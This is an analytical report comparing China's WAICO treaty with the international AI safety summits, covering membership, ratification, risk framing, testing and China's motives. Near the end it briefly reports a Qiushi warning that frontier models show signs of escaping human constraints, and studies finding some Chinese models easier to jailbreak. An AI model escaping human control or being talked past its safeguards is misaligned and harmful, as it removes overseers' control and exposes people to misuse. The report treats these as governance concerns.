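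Outsiders will be able to check whether China delivers the training places and the warning system, because it has attached numbers to both. Most of the earlier texts gave neither quantities nor deadlines.

### Members

Five more countries signed the agreement at a ceremony with Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin on 31 July 2026: Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam. Their signatures appear in Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). With Dominica, Georgia and Tanzania, the total reached 37 by early August. SESEC lists them as follows, counting Russia under Asia:

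| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed later |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Senegal, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Zambia, Mozambique, Lesotho, South Africa | Togo, Sudan, Tanzania |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
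| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

A Chinese government-linked science exchange centre estimated that these 37 countries hold nearly half of the world's population and territory. The population estimate is generous, since the national totals add up to about 40 percent. China alone accounts for more than a third of the 37 countries' combined population.

Another country had joined by November. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said there were 38 founding members in Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026), but did not name the new one. His count includes the new member, so China gives founding status to countries that signed after the July ceremony.

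### Is WAICO operating yet?

China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption, ratifies agreement* (2026). China was the first country to ratify it, almost four months after the signing, although the other governments had called themselves founding members since the summer.

Russia followed on 18 November by publishing a government decree accepting the agreement. Kazakov (2026), in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, reports that Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed the decree and that it instructs the foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government. That instruction suggests China is the treaty's depositary, the government that keeps the official record of which states have joined.

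The agreement was probably not yet in force in late November, since two acceptances would be a low threshold for an organisation with 38 signatories. On 9 November Guo still described WAICO as in preparation. He said China would work to get it running, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South, and he invited more countries to join. He did not announce a head, a budget or a date for the first Council meeting.

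## How do the two tracks compare, and why does China pursue both?

Governments on both tracks have promised safe AI and help for poorer countries, but they have not given anyone the power to inspect an advanced model. The tracks differ more in who takes part, how precisely governments describe the dangers, and whether they object to American export controls.

### Five points of comparison

| | AI summits | China's own track |
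|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Governments that the host invites; companies and civil society groups also attend | Any state can join WAICO; its Council can admit other states and intergovernmental bodies as observers |
| Risks named | Cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control at Bletchley and Seoul; much less detail in New Delhi | Loss of human control, misuse, foreign interference and unequal access, with no thresholds for severe risk |
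| Sovereignty and export restrictions | Bletchley allows for different national laws and does not mention export controls | Respect for sovereignty and opposition to technological barriers |
| Promises to developing countries | Mainly voluntary cooperation on access and skills | Training places, regional centres and a weather-warning system |
| Enforcement | None | A treaty, but official accounts mention no inspections or penalties |

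WAICO's rules are more open to governments than the summits' are, because no host decides who may join, but they are less open to companies and civil society groups. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, sees this as part of a wider pattern. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert views from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, he notes that China prefers UN processes run by states to the Internet Governance Forum, where companies and campaigners also take part.

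The most precise description of risk is in the Seoul ministers' statement, which China did not sign. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, says that WAICO treats safety partly as a problem of unequal access to AI between countries. A poor country may well have more to fear from exclusion than from a rogue model. But wider access does not by itself prevent misuse, and it could make the most capable models easier to misuse.

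China has used its own track to object to export restrictions since 2023. In July 2026 Xi told the Shanghai conference that countries should not overstretch the idea of national security in AI. The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China’s AI governance offensive* (2026) reads this as an attack on American controls and calls it "particularly rich", since China treats access to its own rare earths as a security matter. WAICO does not seem to require members to take sides. Xinhua reported in July that joining would not affect members' cooperation with third parties, so a member could keep buying American chips.

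China's offer to developing countries is more concrete than the summits', but it may not address their largest shortage, computing power. The offer includes cooperation centres with six regional groups, among them the African Union and the Arab League. In *The Differentiated Global South*, Cai and Guan (2026) argue that a country is truly included only when it can evaluate models, regulate what it buys, build datasets and get computing power. They count about 260 data centres in Africa, less than 6 percent of the American total. Training courses would help countries evaluate models and regulate what they buy, but would do little to get them computing power.

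Whether a treaty is easier to enforce than a declaration depends on what members have to do. According to Xinhua, WAICO is a platform for exchange and cooperation that will place no "unnecessary" limits on members' AI development. Members could therefore have binding duties to the organisation but none that affect how their companies build models.

### How many countries are in both?

Twenty-eight countries signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and 37 named countries had signed the WAICO agreement by early August 2026. Only four countries signed both: Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya. China now counts a 38th founding member beyond those 37, so the overlap could be five at most.

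The small overlap shows that WAICO lacks most of the countries that matter for building advanced AI. The United States, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which all play important roles in making advanced chips or the machines that produce them, signed at Bletchley but have not joined WAICO. Any limits WAICO set on frontier models would apply to Chinese developers but not American ones.

It does not show that governments had to choose between the tracks. Britain invited a small group to Bletchley, so most of WAICO's other 33 members probably never had the chance to sign. A fairer test is to look only at developing countries. Apart from China, eleven Bletchley signatories belong to the UN's Group of 77:

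- Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya joined WAICO.
- Chile, India, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were not among the 37.

Of the eleven developing countries that signed at Bletchley, three (27 percent) also signed the WAICO agreement, compared with about 22 percent of the whole Group of 77. So signing at Bletchley does not seem to have discouraged developing countries from signing the WAICO agreement, although one more or one fewer signature among the eleven would change their figure by nine percentage points.

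Relations with China probably matter more. India has signed at every summit and hosted the latest, but it sent only a mid-level delegation to Shanghai in July and stayed out of WAICO. India's World's *China’s WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order* attributes this to the state of the two countries' relations and to concern about Chinese influence over critical technologies. Seven of the eleven members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, have signed the WAICO treaty. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China had been "making inroads" in the region through AI capacity building, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

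### Which track moves faster?

The gaps between summits have grown. At Bletchley, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced a second summit in six months and a third in a year, according to Computer Weekly. The Seoul summit was almost on time, but Paris came nine months after Seoul, about three months later than planned. New Delhi followed twelve months later, and Geneva is due sixteen months after that.

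WAICO took 355 days to go from Premier Li's proposal to the signing ceremony, which is quick for a treaty. The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, took almost three years from President Eisenhower's proposal in 1953 to its approval in 1956. But WAICO's founders, unlike the IAEA's, did not have to agree on inspections.

The WAICO agreement also leaves some decisions for later. The Council's annual plenary will elect a chairperson "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution", but Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, notes that the agreement does not define the chairperson's powers. He expects the Council's rules of procedure to settle such matters.

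A summit has finished most of its work once governments endorse the declaration, whereas WAICO was still not running sixteen months after Li's proposal.

### Has either track produced testing or verification?

The summits have led to some testing of advanced models, mainly through national bodies. The British and American AI safety institutes worked with developers to test some models before release, including OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. China took no part in these tests. The British government told Parliament after the Bletchley summit that Yoshua Bengio would lead a scientific report on frontier AI.

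WAICO has not tested anything, and its announced priorities do not include testing. Neither track has created a shared system for reporting incidents or a way for outsiders to verify that a developer has kept its promises.

A Chinese legal scholar has described a much stronger organisation. Jianyun Huang of Sun Yat-sen University set out the design in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), published eight days after the signing. Huang's version of WAICO would have:

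- binding safety standards and testing rules for high-risk AI
- incident reporting and checks on whether members comply
- a facility for evaluating frontier models
- a technology fund and a shared pool of computing power for poorer countries

The technology fund and computing pool are close to WAICO's development aims, but the rest goes well beyond what China has announced. Huang suggests starting with a general treaty and adding obligations in later protocols as members agree to them. A modest first step could follow civil aviation, where a country that departs from an international standard must notify the aviation agency of the difference. WAICO's Council could set up a body to run a similar system for AI, but members would have to accept the kind of duties that China has so far played down.

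### Four explanations for China's own track

Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, argues that China is taking advantage of American withdrawal from digital diplomacy. The Trump administration has cut the State Department's cyber diplomacy staff and left international groups working on digital rights and cybersecurity. Basu expects China to build agreement inside WAICO and then carry it into the UN. China and Zambia already co-chair a UN group on AI capacity building, made up of 80 countries and UN bodies, and Zambia has since joined WAICO.

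The best reply, from the same essay, is that developing countries use Chinese AI and attend Chinese seminars without adopting China's whole approach. Basu thinks full alignment is unlikely, and wrote in May 2026 that these countries had not backed China's proposed institutions. The July signing made that last point out of date, but the broader one still holds because members have agreed to so little.

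**State control of information.** Caster sees WAICO as one of several parallel institutions through which China promotes "cyber sovereignty", the idea that each state should control its own part of the internet. Even if WAICO doesn't replace other forums, Chinese practice could gradually seem normal if the organization trains officials and helps write standards, and members could promote that practice elsewhere. Caster also points to a Chinese position paper on cyber governance, presented at the UN the same week, which makes similar arguments about sovereignty.

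However, governments often tighten control of information without China's help. Basu notes that India and Indonesia, both democracies, have blocked content or shut down the internet, and says such controls mainly reflect domestic politics. Caster accepts that China's bid for leadership is still mostly an aspiration.

**Existing aid and new markets.** Blablová thinks WAICO mostly seems to bring together work that China already does with individual countries. For example, China's AI centres with Laos and the BRICS group of emerging economies are older than the agreement. She expects WAICO to give China more partners, steady support for its positions at the UN, and new markets for Chinese models. Chinese norms might then spread through the technology rather than through official documents.

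An organisation can still give its members more influence than bilateral aid does. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, has proposed a network of AI schools and research centres under WAICO, according to Global Times' *Beyond competition* (2026). The commercial benefit is also uncertain. In the CEIAS collection, the economist Alicia García Herrero points out that leading Chinese developers struggle to charge much for their models because they release them openly. China may gain influence from this without earning much money.

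**Demand from countries left out.** Chinese officials say WAICO responds to developing countries' needs, and CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), a Tsinghua University podcast, says it gives them a stronger voice. Guterres's remarks in Shanghai partly support this, and the UN consultations showed that the demand is real. Bilal Habib Qazi, an analyst in Islamabad, argued in Asia Times (2026) that an invitation to help write the rules is worth accepting even when China's interests shape it.

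Demand is a better explanation for why other governments join than for why China wanted a new body in Shanghai, since China could have given the same money to the UN. Cai and Guan, who work at Fudan University in Shanghai, also warn against treating developing countries as one group, because India and Brazil have far more room to set their own rules than small island states. They recommend contract terms that keep countries from becoming locked in to one foreign supplier, which would protect buyers from Chinese companies as well as American ones.

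### What evidence separates these explanations?

The timing suggests that American withdrawal was not the original cause. By July 2024 China had issued its Initiative and won support for its UN resolution, while the United States was still active on both tracks. Withdrawal could explain why China moved from issuing principles to proposing an organisation in July 2025, six months after Trump returned to office.

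Chinese models also had users before WAICO existed. India's World cites figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among models from many companies. In the last week of June 2026, OpenRouter's users processed 25 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) with Chinese models, 78 percent more than with American ones. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, and its figures exclude people who use ChatGPT directly, so they probably overstate the Chinese share of the whole market. Even so, Chinese companies did not need a treaty to reach customers abroad, though WAICO might matter more for sales to governments.

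There is less evidence so far for Caster's view of what WAICO itself will do. The three work areas in Xinhua's report do not include controls on online content. The content of the training courses will be a better guide, particularly if they teach officials how to regulate speech. The UN dialogue in New York in May 2027 will be an early test of Basu's prediction, because WAICO's members could arrive with a common position.

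For now, Blablová's account fits best. The specific pledges so far have come from China, and they continue the kind of help it already gave. Other countries accepted the offer because they wanted the help.

China has other reasons to keep going to the summits. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore quoted in The Strategist's article, says China wants access to foreign models, talent, chips and research. WAICO's members can supply little of this, while many of the countries that could supply more attend the summits. Attending also commits China to little, since it can decline to sign, as it did in Seoul. On its own track, China can choose the subjects. Basu Chandola of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, calls this "selective shaping", in which China concentrates on technical standards, capacity building and coalitions of developing countries, where it has an advantage.

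### Does China's concern about safety go beyond diplomacy?

China's statements at home are better evidence of its plans than its speeches to foreign guests. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). This followed up on Xi's July promise to improve China's AI laws and standards. But Huang notes that China has discussed a comprehensive AI law without passing one, and the agency's statement did not change that.

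The same month, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Party officials read Qiushi, so the warning was also for a domestic audience. But the essay was about global governance, and a warning about danger also supports China's case for a larger role in it.

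China has also discussed these risks directly with the United States. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel goes further on incidents than anything from the AI summits or WAICO. It would also be more demanding for China than a declaration, because using it could mean telling a rival about a failure at a Chinese company. Its value will depend on what the two governments count as an incident and how soon they report one.

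Presidents Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while the Chinese account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement.

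Another reason for doubt is that, in studies Blablová cites, some leading Chinese models were easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards) than comparable Western ones. She thinks WAICO could make AI safer by encouraging more rigorous testing, since many of its members are likely to use Chinese models.
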